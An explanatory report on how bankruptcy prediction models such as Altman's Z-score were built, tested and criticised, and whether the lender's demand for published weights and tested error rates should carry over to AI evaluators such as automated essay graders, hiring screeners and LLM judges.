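# Bankruptcy models and AI evaluators: does the lender's demand for evidence carry over?

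## Default models, AI evaluators and the demand for evidence

A default model estimates statistically whether a borrower or a firm will fail to pay its debts or go bankrupt. It converts measurements, usually ratios from a firm's accounts, into a score or a probability. The best-known example, the Z-score that the finance professor Edward Altman published in 1968, is a weighted sum of five such ratios. Statisticians call such a sum a discriminant function because they choose the weights to separate two groups, here bankrupt and surviving firms. A firm that scores below a cut-off counts as likely to fail.

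Researchers who publish a bankruptcy model are expected to publish its variables, its weights, and the number of mistakes it made on firms not used to build it. AI systems now evaluate schoolwork, job applications and the output of other AI systems, usually without published weights and sometimes without a published error count. Knowing why lenders wanted this evidence helps show whether it makes sense to ask for it from AI evaluators too.

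### What a mistake costs

Lenders are the obvious users of default models. *Corporate Failure Prediction* (Braunsberger and Aschauer, 2025) also lists investors, rating agencies, auditors, regulators and purchasing managers. A purchasing manager may need to know whether the firm's only supplier of a part is about to collapse.

All of these users can make two kinds of error. In Altman's usage, a Type I error is passing a firm that then fails, which leaves a bank with a bad loan. A Type II error is flagging a firm that survives, which loses the bank a good customer. Altman (2000), in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies*, estimated the cost of each. From 1971–1975 records of 26 of the largest American banks and 33 smaller ones, he put the loss on a bad loan at about 70%. Refusing a sound borrower costs only the forgone interest, less what the bank earns by investing the money more safely.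 Altman set this cost at 2%, more by assumption than by measurement. On these figures, one bad loan costs as much as 35 wrongful refusals.

But failures are rare, which limits the total loss from missing them. Altman assumed that 2% of firms go bankrupt within a year or two. Suppose 1,000 firms each ask a bank for $100,000, and 20 of them will fail. If the bank lends to everyone, it loses $70,000 on each of the 20 failures, or $1.4 million. If it refuses everyone, it forgoes $2,000 on each of the 980 sound firms, or $1.96 million. If it uses a model that catches 16 of the 20 failures and wrongly flags 98 of the sound firms, the cost is 4 × $70,000 plus 98 × $2,000, or $476,000. Yet the model is right about only 898 firms, while lending to everyone is right about 980. Judging the two by their percentage of correct answers would therefore favor lending to everyone, which costs nearly three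 times as much.

A lender therefore needs to know both error rates and the cost of each error. *The Impact of Incorporating the Cost of Errors into Bankruptcy Prediction Models* makes the same comparison against a bank that lends to every applicant, and finds that prediction models do better only under certain conditions. The best cut-off also depends on who is using the model. An auditor who publicly doubts a client's survival may lose the client, and a fund manager who keeps a failing company's shares may be sued, so neither should use the bank's cut-off.

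### Overfitting

An error rate means little without knowing which firms it came from. Altman warns that a model's accuracy is "biased upward" when it classifies the same firms that were used to set its weights. Part of the bias comes from accidents in the sample, and the rest comes from the analyst's search through many candidate measurements for the few that happened to work. This problem is called overfitting, where the model fits accidents of the development sample and its accuracy drops on new cases.

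In an invented example, an analyst has a file on 20 firms, 10 of which failed. The file records 30 details about each firm, including its debts, its profits, the chairman's age and the month in which its accounts close. Rule A predicts that a firm will have the same outcome as the firm in the file that most resembles it across all 30 details. Rule B flags a firm if its debts exceed 60% of its assets.

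Rule A makes no mistakes on the 20 firms in the file, because the firm that most resembles each one is that firm itself. Rule B makes three (15%). On 20 new firms, Rule A gets nine wrong (45%), hardly better than a coin toss, and Rule B gets four wrong (20%). Rule A does badly because most of the thirty details have nothing to do with failure, so a new firm's closest match is close mostly by luck. Twenty firms are too few to establish either rule's true error rate. But regardless of the new results, Rule A's perfect record was no evidence of its accuracy on new firms, because the rule would make no mistakes on any file it was built from.

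The usual precaution against overfitting is to test the model on a hold-out sample, a set of cases that the analyst didn't use to build it. An out-of-time sample, which comes from a later period, is a harder test because the economy may have changed. These tests can reveal overfitting but don't prevent it.

Altman and two colleagues built ZETA, a 1977 successor to the Z-score, from 53 bankrupt and 58 surviving firms. They fitted two models to the same seven measurements, a weighted sum with seven weights and a quadratic form, which adds the squares and products of the measurements and so has 35 parameters. A statistical test on the sample favoured the quadratic form, though both models classified 92.8% of the original firms correctly. In a stricter check, the team set aside one firm at a time and classified it with a model built on the rest. The weighted sum scored 91.0% and the quadratic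 form 86.5%. On accounts from five years before bankruptcy, which had not been used to build either model, the weighted sum still identified about 70% of the failing firms, while the quadratic form identified fewer than half. A single study of 111 firms cannot show that flexible models always do worse on such checks, but in this one the results on the original sample gave no sign of the difference.

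### Two senses of "black box"

ZETA's quadratic form would still fit on a single page. People call many later models black boxes because nobody can trace how they get from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from those whose owners keep them secret.

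Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. Judging from its documentation, Rudin thinks people outside the company could understand the formula if they could see it. ZETA is a similar black box. Altman names its seven measurements but withholds the weights because a company sells the scores to subscribers. Some neural networks are black boxes even though anyone can download their weights, because no one can follow how billions of numbers turn an essay into a grade.

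Secrecy and complexity have different remedies. An owner can end secrecy by publishing the formula or by showing it to an inspector in confidence, and a court or a legislature can order either. Neither can make a complicated model readable by order, so its users have to replace it with a simpler one, settle for an approximate explanation of its outputs, or rely on tests instead. Commercial language models tend to be both secret and complicated, so disclosure alone would not make them readable.

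### AI evaluators

An AI evaluator is an AI system that produces an assessment, such as a grade, a ranking of applicants or a verdict on another model's answer. It need not resemble a chatbot.

One AI evaluator is the engine that grades written answers in STAAR, the Texas state school tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine is trained on answers that people have already scored, so that it can reproduce the score a person would give. At least a quarter of the answers then go to human scorers, including those on which the engine's confidence is low, and the human score is final. In spring 2024, the engine alone scored about 72% of the 9.69 million answers in reading and writing, according to the agency's technical report *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

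Pupils' results and public money are both at stake, since the agency says that scoring by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that schools asked for 64,489 rescorings in spring 2026, up from 21,620 the year before, and that the state raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had given 58% of those scores and people the rest. These shares don't show how often either makes errors, because schools chose which answers to send back and computers initially score well over half of all answers. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) adds that scores changed on less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers, but that total includes answers nobody asked to have rescored. In Massachusetts, a technical fault led to wrong scores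 on roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

Software that screens job applicants works earlier in a decision, often before any person has looked at the file. An applicant may therefore lose the chance to be considered at all. The American company Workday sells employers software that compares a résumé with a job posting, measures how well an application matches an opening, and brings up past applicants for recruiters. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026) reports that a plaintiff suing the company says its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday replies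 that it "made none of the decisions they challenge" and that there is no evidence its AI scored these people. In November 2026 it asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group. These are allegations so far, but they point to a difference from lending. A bank that refuses a sound borrower loses some interest itself, whereas wrongly rejecting a job applicant mostly harms the applicant.

The third kind of evaluator, the LLM judge, is a large language model prompted with criteria or a scoring rubric to assess another model's output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines LLM judges similarly and notes that they are cheaper and faster than human graders. They also have known biases, including a preference for text they generated themselves. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) write that LLM judges are widely used, including in the social sciences,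 but that there are no standardised and transparent ways to show that a given judge works.

Developers and researchers use the scores to decide which model is better, and sometimes whether a model is safe. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM judges with clinicians on whether 50 answers from medical AI dealt properly with their uncertainty. The stricter clinician approved 52% of the answers, and each judge approved between 14 and 32 percentage points more. Some of that gap may be disagreement among the human raters, but a hospital that relied on the judges would think the medical system safer than this clinician did.

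### Evidenced identification

Bankruptcy researchers expect anyone who calls a firm likely to fail to state the method's variables and weights, and how often it errs on firms that were not used to build it. This custom has no settled name, so this report calls it "evidenced identification". Researchers have followed it unevenly. *Twenty-five years of z-scores*, a study of a well-known British model, criticises earlier checks because they confused predicting failures in advance with sorting firms after the event.

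Evidenced identification combines three demands. Readable form means that a person can see which inputs count, and for how much. Tested accuracy means that someone has measured both kinds of error on cases that weren't used to build the model. Independent checking means that a person with no stake in the model can repeat the test or run a new one. The Z-score meets all three more or less together, since anyone with the formula and a set of company accounts can do the checking.

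One can also be present without the other. ZETA has published error rates, but a reader without a subscription cannot compute a single score, and the people who built the model also reported its tests. The Texas engine does well on tested accuracy. Its developers used 70% of the sample answers to build the scoring models, 15% to combine them and 15% to test them, and every question met the report's criteria in spring 2024. However, the report documents the procedures of Cambium Assessment, the company whose engine was tested, and no parent could learn from it why a particular essay got a low mark.

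Even tested accuracy is hard to establish where no bankruptcy court settles who was right. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two human panels. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers, so the judge looks respectable or useless depending on which panel it is compared with.

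People who call a firm likely to fail are expected to meet all three demands, but views differ on whether people who rely on an opaque AI evaluator should have to as well. One view is that they should, and that a readable model should do the judging where the stakes are high. Another is that the model should be tested and independently checked but need not be readable, because good performance on unseen cases is the evidence that matters. A third is that the demand does not transfer as it stands. On this view, evaluators need another kind of evidence because, unlike with a loan, often no later event shows whether a grade or ranking was right.

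## How the Z-score was built, tested and criticised

In the 1960s, credit analysts judged a firm by comparing its accounting ratios with rules of thumb, usually one ratio at a time. This method gives no clear answer when the ratios conflict, as when a firm has poor profits but plenty of cash. Altman's 1968 paper, *Financial Ratios, Discriminant Analysis and the Prediction of Corporate Bankruptcy*, used bankruptcy to show that ratios are more useful in combination. Altman had to decide which ratios to include and how to set their weights objectively.

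### Fisher's discriminant

Altman set the weights using a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher had published in 1936. The method finds the weights for a discriminant function that make the gap between the two groups' average scores as large as possible relative to the spread of scores within the groups.

*Discriminant Analysis and the Altman Z-Score* gives the full derivation. Let w be the list of weights, d the list of differences between the two groups' average ratios, and S the pooled covariance matrix. This matrix is a table of how much each ratio varies within a group and how each pair of ratios moves together, averaged over the two groups.

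1. The gap between the groups' average scores is w·d, which means each difference times its weight, added up.
2. The variance of the scores within a group is wᵀSw.
3. Fisher's criterion is the squared gap divided by that variance, (w·d)² / wᵀSw.
4. At the maximum, a tiny change in any weight leaves the criterion unchanged. Setting its derivative to zero gives (wᵀSw) d = (w·d) Sw.
5. The two bracketed terms are single numbers, and multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change how well the score separates the groups. So Sw is proportional to d, and w is proportional to S⁻¹d.

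The weights are therefore the differences in group averages multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the ratios were uncorrelated, each weight would be the difference in averages divided by that ratio's variance, so the full inverse matrix is needed only when the ratios are correlated.

In an invented example, two ratios, earnings and sales, are measured in standard deviations. Survivors average one standard deviation more than failures on earnings, and the groups have the same average sales. Within each group, firms with unusually low earnings tend to have unusually high sales, with a correlation of −0.6. Fisher's formula then gives sales 60% of the weight of earnings, although sales alone could not tell the groups apart. Sales help because a survivor with low earnings usually has high sales, which raise its score. If the ratios follow bell curves and the groups are equally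 common, earnings alone would misclassify 31% of firms, and the two ratios together 27%.

No other rule does better than the weighted sum if the ratios jointly follow bell curves, and if they vary and move together in the same way in both groups. *Financial Distress Modelling Revisited* (Watson, 1999), a study of British company failures, reports that accounting ratios often fail the bell-curve condition. The weighted sum can still be useful when they do, but its accuracy then has to be shown by tests rather than theory.

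### From 22 ratios to five

Altman collected 33 manufacturers that had filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965. He paired them with 33 surviving manufacturers, drawn at random from firms of similar size in the same industries, and used accounts from the same years. The failed firms' last accounts were, on average, seven and a half months old when they filed. Altman was unhappy with the twenty-year span because average ratios shift over time. He would have preferred to build the model on data from one period and test it on the next, but he lacked the data.

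He started with 22 ratios, chosen because they were popular in earlier studies or seemed relevant, along with a few new ones. To cut them down, he ran many combinations through a computer and compared their statistical significance, the correlations among the ratios and the accuracy of the predictions. He also used his own judgement. The result was a set of five, which he did not claim was the best possible:

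Z = 1.2X1 + 1.4X2 + 3.3X3 + 0.6X4 + 1.0X5

The table defines each ratio, gives its average in the two groups, and works out the score of an invented firm.

| Ratio | Average, failed firms | Average, surviving firms | Invented firm | Weight | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1: working capital (current assets minus current liabilities) / total assets | −0.061 | 0.414 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.120 |
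| X2: retained earnings (profits kept in the firm since it began) / total assets | −0.626 | 0.355 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.210 |
| X3: earnings before interest and taxes / total assets | −0.318 | 0.154 | 0.05 | 3.3 | 0.165 |
| X4: market value of shares / total liabilities | 0.401 | 2.477 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.480 |
| X5: sales / total assets | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.200 |
| **Z** | | | | | **2.175** |

The failed firms had an average score of −0.29 and the survivors 5.02. Altman found that a cut-off of 2.675 produced the fewest mistakes, so the invented firm, at 2.175, counts as likely to fail. But that classification is weak, because the firm's score is in what Altman calls the "zone of ignorance", the range starting at 1.81 in which the formula misclassified firms.

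Because the weights are public, anyone can work out what would change the verdict. The firm's score is 0.5 points below the cut-off. If its share price doubled and nothing else changed, X4 would add another 0.48 and the score would reach 2.655, still just too low. This sensitivity to share prices is a weakness in a boom. The average score of American industrial firms rose from between 4 and 5 in 1970–1995 to almost 10 in 1999, and Altman attributes most of the increase to the stock market.

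The formula also counts against young firms, which have had little time to accumulate profits and so have a low X2. Altman accepts this and defends it on the ground that young firms fail more often. About half the firms that failed in 1993 were in their first five years. A lender can see this penalty in the formula and judge whether Altman's reason justifies marking down a sound young firm.

Even so, the five weights alone don't show how much each ratio matters. More than half of the invented firm's score comes from the sales ratio, X5, but the difference in average X5 between the two groups is worth only 0.4 points, compared with about 1.6 points for earnings. On its own, X5 does not differ significantly between the groups, and Altman would have dropped it if he had tested the ratios one by one. He nevertheless ranks it second in its contribution to separating the groups because of how it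 relates to the other four ratios, much as sales did in the two-ratio example. Working out that contribution requires the covariance matrix as well as the formula.

Users can also get the wrong score by entering the ratios in the wrong form. The formula first appeared with weights of 0.012, 0.014, 0.033, 0.006 and 0.999, and users had to enter the first four ratios as percentages (10, not 0.10). Someone who entered the invented firm's ratios as decimals would get 1.21 instead of 2.175 and wrongly place the firm well below the zone of ignorance.

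### The tests

The formula correctly classified 63 of the 66 firms used to build it (95%). It missed two of the 33 failures and wrongly flagged one of the 33 survivors. Altman then applied it to 25 other bankrupt firms of similar size, and it correctly classified 24 of them (96%). This surprised him, because a model normally does worse on new cases.

In a separate test on surviving firms, Altman used manufacturers that had made a loss in 1958 or 1961 but had not gone bankrupt, because he thought healthy firms would be too easy to classify. The formula correctly classified 52 of the 66 firms (79%) as non-bankrupt. Ten of the 14 misclassified firms had scores between 1.81 and 2.67, inside the zone of ignorance. This hold-out test used firms from the same decades as the original sample, so it did not test the formula on a later period.

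The out-of-time tests came later and covered failures up to 1999. The table gives the share of failing firms the formula identified in each sample. Its last column uses accounts published a year earlier.

| Sample of failing firms | Caught, cut-off 2.67 | Caught, cut-off 1.81 | Caught one year earlier, cut-off 2.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample (33) | 94% | 88% | 72% |
| New firms (25) | 96% | 92% | 80% |
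| 1969–1975 (86) | 82% | 75% | 68% |
| 1976–1995 (110) | 85% | 78% | 75% |
| 1997–1999 (120) | 94% | 84% | 74% |

Accuracy falls quickly as the forecast period lengthens. Of the bankrupt firms in the original sample, the formula correctly identified 48% using accounts from three years before bankruptcy, 29% from four years before and 36% from five. Altman concluded that it forecasts accurately up to two years ahead.

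Catching 94% of failures three decades later is impressive for a formula fitted to 66 firms, but the three later samples contain only failing firms. They measure how often the formula misses a failure, not how often it wrongly flags a healthy firm. A rule that flagged every firm would have caught 100% of the failures in each sample.

False alarms, the other kind of error, became more common. Altman reports that 15–20% of all firms came to score below 1.81, and in 1999 more than 20% of the American industrial firms in Compustat, a large database of company accounts, scored that low. In the early test, only four of the 66 loss-making survivors (6%) had done so, even though Altman had chosen them as an exceptionally hard test. He now recommends 1.81 as the more realistic cut-off, which reduces false alarms but misses more failures.

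### Search bias

Altman warned that the 95% accuracy on the original sample was too high, partly because of sampling error and partly because of what he calls "search bias", which here comes from picking the best five ratios out of 22. There are 26,334 ways to pick five, and although Altman didn't try them all, trying far fewer is enough to produce a misleadingly high accuracy figure.

Suppose an analyst tries 100 unrelated formulas, each of which would classify 80% of all firms correctly. On a sample of 66 firms, some will beat 80% by chance, and the best will typically get about 60 right, or 91%. If the analyst publishes that formula and its score, readers will expect 91% accuracy but get 80% on new firms. Formulas built from the same 22 ratios overlap, so trying 100 of them would inflate the best score less, but would still inflate it.

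This kind of overfitting can occur however easy the formula is to read. The winning formula would have only five weights, all visible, but a reader could not tell from them how many other formulas the analyst had tried. To judge a published accuracy figure, readers need to know how the formula was found as well as the formula itself. Altman did report the list of 22 candidate ratios and the repeated computer runs.

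Altman also tried to measure the search bias. He recalculated the weights five times, each time from a subset of 16 firms, and used them to classify the rest of the original sample. The groups remained clearly distinct, and he concluded that search bias did not appear significant. The check doesn't fully support that conclusion, because he had already picked the five ratios using all 66 firms. Recalculating the weights could show whether the weights fit the sample by chance, but not whether the choice of ratios did.

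The 25 new bankrupt firms are better evidence because they played no part in the search, but they are a small sample. A formula that catches 85% of failures on average would catch at least 24 out of 25 about one time in eleven. The later samples, with catch rates of 82% to 94%, suggest that the true rate was somewhat below 96% and that Altman's search had found a real pattern.

### Matched samples and the base rate

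Half the firms in Altman's original sample had failed. The formula flagged 32 firms in that sample, and 31 of them had failed, so 97% of its flags were right. Altman assumed that about 2% of firms go bankrupt within a year or two, so a much smaller share of flags would be right if a bank used the formula on ordinary applicants.

Suppose 1,000 firms apply for loans and 20 of them will fail. If the formula catches 96% of failures, it flags about 19 of the 20. If it clears 79% of survivors, it also flags about 208 of the other 980. About 19 of the 227 flagged firms, or 8%, will fail.

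The 79% comes from firms that were losing money, and a typical borrower should be easier to clear. If the formula cleared 97% of survivors, as it did in the original sample, about 39% of flagged firms would fail. But the 97% is probably too high, because it was measured on the firms used to build the model. In the 1999 data, with a cut-off of 1.81, the formula flagged more than 200 in every 1,000 firms, including 84% of those that failed. If 20 of the 1,000 failed, it would have flagged 17 of them, so again only about 8% of flagged firms would have failed.

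A flag that is right 8% of the time can still be useful, because the flagged firms have four times the average risk and a loan officer can look at them more closely. But it is a poor reason to refuse a loan automatically, and readers would be unlikely to guess the 8% figure from a table reporting 95% accuracy.

Other researchers sampled as Altman did. According to Watson, the accounting researcher Mark Zmijewski reviewed earlier studies in 1984 and found eleven in which exactly half the firms had failed. Researchers like such samples because failures are so scarce that a random sample would have to be huge to include enough of them. The practice hardly affects Fisher's weights, which depend on group averages and variation within groups, not on how common failure is, but it distorts any probability that a model estimates. *On the choice based sample bias in probabilistic bankruptcy prediction*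 (Skogsvik and Skogsvik, 2013) still describes estimation from non-random samples as common, and *On Unbalanced Sampling in Bankruptcy Prediction* (Gruszczyński, 2019) calls it typical.

Oversampling failures is easy to correct for in a logit, a popular type of model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The oversampling shifts the sum by a constant, which the researcher can remove without changing the ranking of companies. Watson gives an example with 37 failed and 1,032 surviving companies, where the researcher uses all the failures but only 37 of the survivors. The correction is to add ln(37/1,032), or about −3.3, to the sum. A company that the uncorrected model gives a 50% chance of failing then has a chance of about 3.5%.

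Watson tried the correction on London-listed companies, building a logit on 137 failures and 1,276 survivors and testing it on 29 failures and 1,152 survivors, mostly from later years. The uncorrected model, with the usual cut-off of 50%, classified 93% of the test companies correctly but identified only 6 of the 29 failures. The corrected model, with a cut-off of 2.5% derived from the data, identified 18, but its overall accuracy fell to 80%. Most of the gain must come from the new cut-off, since adding a constant doesn't change the companies' ranking.

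Watson estimates that the corrected version reduces the cost of errors by 45% if a missed failure costs three times as much as a false alarm. This calculation adds the two error rates as if failures and survivors were equally common, which brings back the problem the correction was meant to solve. The corrected model misses 12 fewer failing companies but raises 163 more false alarms. At Watson's three-to-one ratio, its errors cost about twice as much as the uncorrected model's. It saves money only if a miss costs more than about 14 times as much as a false alarm. Altman estimates this ratio at 35 for bank loans, which would make the saving about 30%.

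Missing accounts can skew a sample as well. Watson identified 255 failed companies for building the model but had complete data for only 137. If companies in trouble are more likely to have incomplete accounts, the ones left in the sample are not typical failures. Watson could not tell whether this had happened, because survivors had gaps in their data too.

### Ohlson and Shumway

Two later models addressed these problems directly. In 1980 James Ohlson, an accounting researcher, published a logit model with nine variables, including the firm's size, its total liabilities divided by its total assets, and whether it had made a loss two years running. If O is the weighted sum, the probability of bankruptcy is 1 / (1 + e^−O), so a sum of 0 means a 50% chance of failure and −3 means 4.7%. The weights can still be interpreted, though they act on the odds. Liabilities over assets has a weight of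 6.03, so if a firm's liabilities rise by a tenth of its assets and nothing else changes, its odds of failure are multiplied by about 1.8. For the firm at 4.7%, the probability would rise to about 8%.

A logit doesn't need ratios that follow bell curves, and it handles yes-or-no variables easily. Ohlson also kept the shares of failed and surviving firms close to those in the population. Watson points out a drawback of this sampling. A researcher who uses every available survivor to build the model has none left for a hold-out sample to test it.

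It isn't clear that the logit predicted much better. *Discriminant Analysis and the Altman Z-Score* credits Ohlson with beating the Z-score on a larger sample, but Watson finds that logits and other alternatives, including early neural networks, perform about as well as discriminant analysis. The more certain gain is that the logit gives a probability of failure rather than a score such as 2.175, so a lender can compare its estimates with what happens. If a bank lends to 1,000 firms with an estimated risk of 4%, about 40 of them should fail.

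Shumway (2001), in *Forecasting Bankruptcy More Accurately*, criticised the Z-score and Ohlson's model for being single-period models, which take one snapshot of each firm. A firm that published accounts for ten years and then failed appears only once, as a failure. The sample omits the nine earlier years, when the firm had similar accounts but survived. Shumway showed that such models are inconsistent, meaning that their estimates don't settle on the right values however much data the researcher collects.

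The alternative is a hazard model, which estimates a firm's chance of failing in each year, given that it has survived so far. The ten-year firm now supplies ten observations, nine followed by survival and one by failure. Shumway showed that researchers could estimate this model with ordinary logit software. In the hazard model, about half of the accounting ratios from earlier models were not statistically significant. A firm's stock-market value, its past returns and the volatility of its shares were strongly related to bankruptcy, and a model that combined them with accounting ratios gave more accurate forecasts on new data.

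Lenders had been able to read those ratios and their weights for years, and could have told a refused borrower exactly how much each ratio had counted. But for about half of the ratios, there was no good evidence that they should have counted, which is a problem for anyone who treats published weights as an explanation.

### Tests on later firms

Because the formula is public, independent researchers have been able to test it on firms very different from the original manufacturers. One example is Grice and Ingram (2001), *Tests of the generalizability of Altman's bankruptcy prediction model*. One of the newest tests is in Oberhößel's master's thesis, *Validity of traditional bankruptcy prediction models during crisis periods* (2026). It cites a 1996 study that had already found both Altman's and Ohlson's models much less accurate on data from the 1980s. Oberhößel applied the models to non-financial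 American public companies from 1998 to 2022. The test sample contained 148 cases of companies about to fail and 2,960 of companies that were not.

With the 2.675 cut-off, the original Z-score missed 23% of the failures and flagged 52% of the survivors. With 1.81, it missed 31% and flagged 40%. Oberhößel used each failing company's second-to-last set of accounts. At that distance from failure, the formula caught 68% to 80% of failures in Altman's own samples of new firms, so the 77% caught here with the 2.675 cut-off is in line with his results. But the formula has become much worse at clearing sound firms. If 20 of 1,000 firms fail, a flag at the 2.675 cut-off would now be right about 3% of the time, barely better than the 2% expected from picking firms at random.

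This is partly because Altman designed the formula for manufacturers, and most of these companies are not manufacturers. He later published a version for other industries, which drops the sales ratio and uses the book value of equity instead of its market value. That version did no better in Oberhößel's test, missing 21% of failures and flagging 55% of survivors.

Oberhößel also recalculated the weights, using 229 of the more recent failures and 229 matched survivors. This made the Z-score worse. It missed 29% of failures and flagged 57% of survivors. None of the same five ratios was statistically significant in a separate logit. With new weights, Ohlson's nine variables missed 26% of failures and flagged 34% of survivors. This was the best result of the models in the thesis, though the error rates were still far above those in the original studies.

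The recalculated Z-score has a small negative weight on X2, so a history of losses slightly improves a company's score, the reverse of its effect in Altman's 1968 model. Oberhößel traces this to the many technology companies now on the stock market, which spend heavily on growth for years before they make a profit. Amazon, for example, had negative retained earnings for its first eleven years as a public company. Among the survivors in the new sample, accumulated losses averaged more than three times total assets, so X2 no longer separated them clearly from the bankrupt companies, though it had in Altman's sample.

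## Three answers to whether the demand carries over

Oberhößel could find the fault in X2 because Altman had published the formula and because public records showed which companies later went bankrupt. People who rely on an AI evaluator often have no formula to read and no later event to compare its verdicts with. The three answers are to insist on a readable formula, rely on thorough tests, or look for another kind of evidence.

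Few of the people whose arguments support these answers have compared lending with AI evaluators, so applying an argument about one to the other often goes beyond what they have argued.

### Readable models where the stakes are high

If the demand carries over in full, a system that can cause someone to lose a job or a school place should be as readable as the Z-score, and its owner should also publish its error rates. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the fullest argument for readable models. She writes about courts, hospitals and lenders, and does not discuss software that grades essays or judges other models' answers.

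She objects to a common compromise, in which a company keeps its black box and adds a second, simpler model to explain it. She argues that the second model cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the black box, and the company could use it instead. So it must be wrong in some cases, and readers can't tell which. If the two models agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong.

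A second model that nearly always agrees with the first may still reach its answers in a different way. The news organisation ProPublica included race in a simple model of COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this conclusion was unjustified. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that uses only age and criminal history.

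A published formula would also show judges what a score leaves out. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current charge is, so judges have to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Similarly, a teacher who knows that the scanner lost the last page of an essay could correct a marked checklist, but would have to guess how much to add if given only a grade.

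Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, which is that they are more accurate. She calls it a myth that greater accuracy always means less readability, at least for data in tables of meaningful measurements. One of her examples is a model with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for defendants aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for any defendant with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

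A computer found those rules by searching for the model with the lowest value of

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. A three-rule model that misclassifies 34% of cases then has a value of 0.37, which is better than the 0.43 of a 13-rule model that misclassifies 30%. The search is hard because there are so many possible rule lists, but on the Florida data it took less than a minute.

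Some of Rudin's evidence comes from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. According to Rudin, the readable models did just as well as the black boxes, and one she had helped build won a prize. She hypothesizes that readable models as accurate as black boxes exist in many fields. Her reasoning is that a limited set of data usually allows many different models to fit almost equally well, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is readable.

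She also proposes a rule for certain high-stakes decisions that would bar anyone from deploying a black box if a readable model performed equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives a reason for treating such decisions separately. Machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, but in high-stakes decisions even a single mistake may be unacceptable.

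### What a readable evaluator would look like

Rudin's evidence on accuracy concerns tables of meaningful measurements, so it doesn't settle whether a readable model could grade an essay well. The closest thing to a Z-score for written work is probably a rubric of items that someone can check separately, each worth a stated number of points. Here is an invented one for a pupil's report on a science experiment.

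| Item | Points available | Met? | Points given |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a prediction before giving the results | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Names the condition that the pupil changed | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Gives units for every measurement | 1 | No | 0 |
| Repeats at least one measurement | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Draws a conclusion that agrees with the results | 4 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | | **5** |

The pupil can see that she lost the most points on the last item and that a successful appeal on it would raise her mark from 5 to 9. A teacher who thinks four points is too much for the conclusion can object to the weight. A common argument for secrecy is that pupils would write to a published rubric. Rudin replies, about scores in general, that if people can game a score, its designers probably built it badly, since raising a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. Most of this rubric meets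 that standard, because a pupil who makes the conclusion agree with the results has usually written a better report, but a rubric that gave points for length would not.

Researchers are already building evaluators along these lines. *ExecRubrics* (2026) turns the rubric into a program that people can inspect and edit. The program can include penalties, alternative ways to earn a point, and safety overrides that could fail a dangerous medical answer however well it did on everything else. *RubricRAG* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that detailed criteria give more reliable and more interpretable assessments than a single overall score.

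But someone or something still has to decide whether each item is met. A simple program can look for units, but deciding whether a conclusion agrees with the results takes a person or a language model, and using a language model reintroduces the black box. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many leading models on checking rubric items against research and programming work done by AI agents. The better models showed promise, but their verdicts on detailed items were still noisy. Checking several items at once saved money but reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies a related fault, in which a judge's verdict on one item changes depending on which other items it judges at the same time, even though the answer stays the same.

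If a model judges each of the five items correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, 23% of reports will contain at least one wrong verdict. The published weights describe only how the points are added. The rubric is still easier to check than a bare grade, because each opaque verdict concerns a narrow question that a teacher can answer by looking at the report.

### The ZETA objection

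Lenders have not always insisted on readable models. Subscribers to ZETA, the model in *ZETA Analysis* (Altman, Haldeman and Narayanan, 1977), pay for scores without seeing the weights. If a secret formula can be good enough for people risking their own money, it seems odd to cite lending as a reason to hold a school or an employer to a stricter standard.

A supporter of readable models can reply that the lender's position is unusual. A bank that buys bad scores loses money on bad loans, so it has a reason to stop buying them. Rudin points out that the company behind a risk score used in court loses nothing when a mistake keeps a prisoner in jail for years. The same is largely true when a hiring score wrongly rejects a job applicant. Buyers in finance have not always been careful either. Rudin compares the sellers of black boxes to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before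 the 2008 crisis.

Altman also published a comparison between ZETA and a readable alternative, which is close to what Rudin's weaker proposal would require. Both models classified the firms that the team used to build ZETA. The table shows the share of each group that each model classified correctly.

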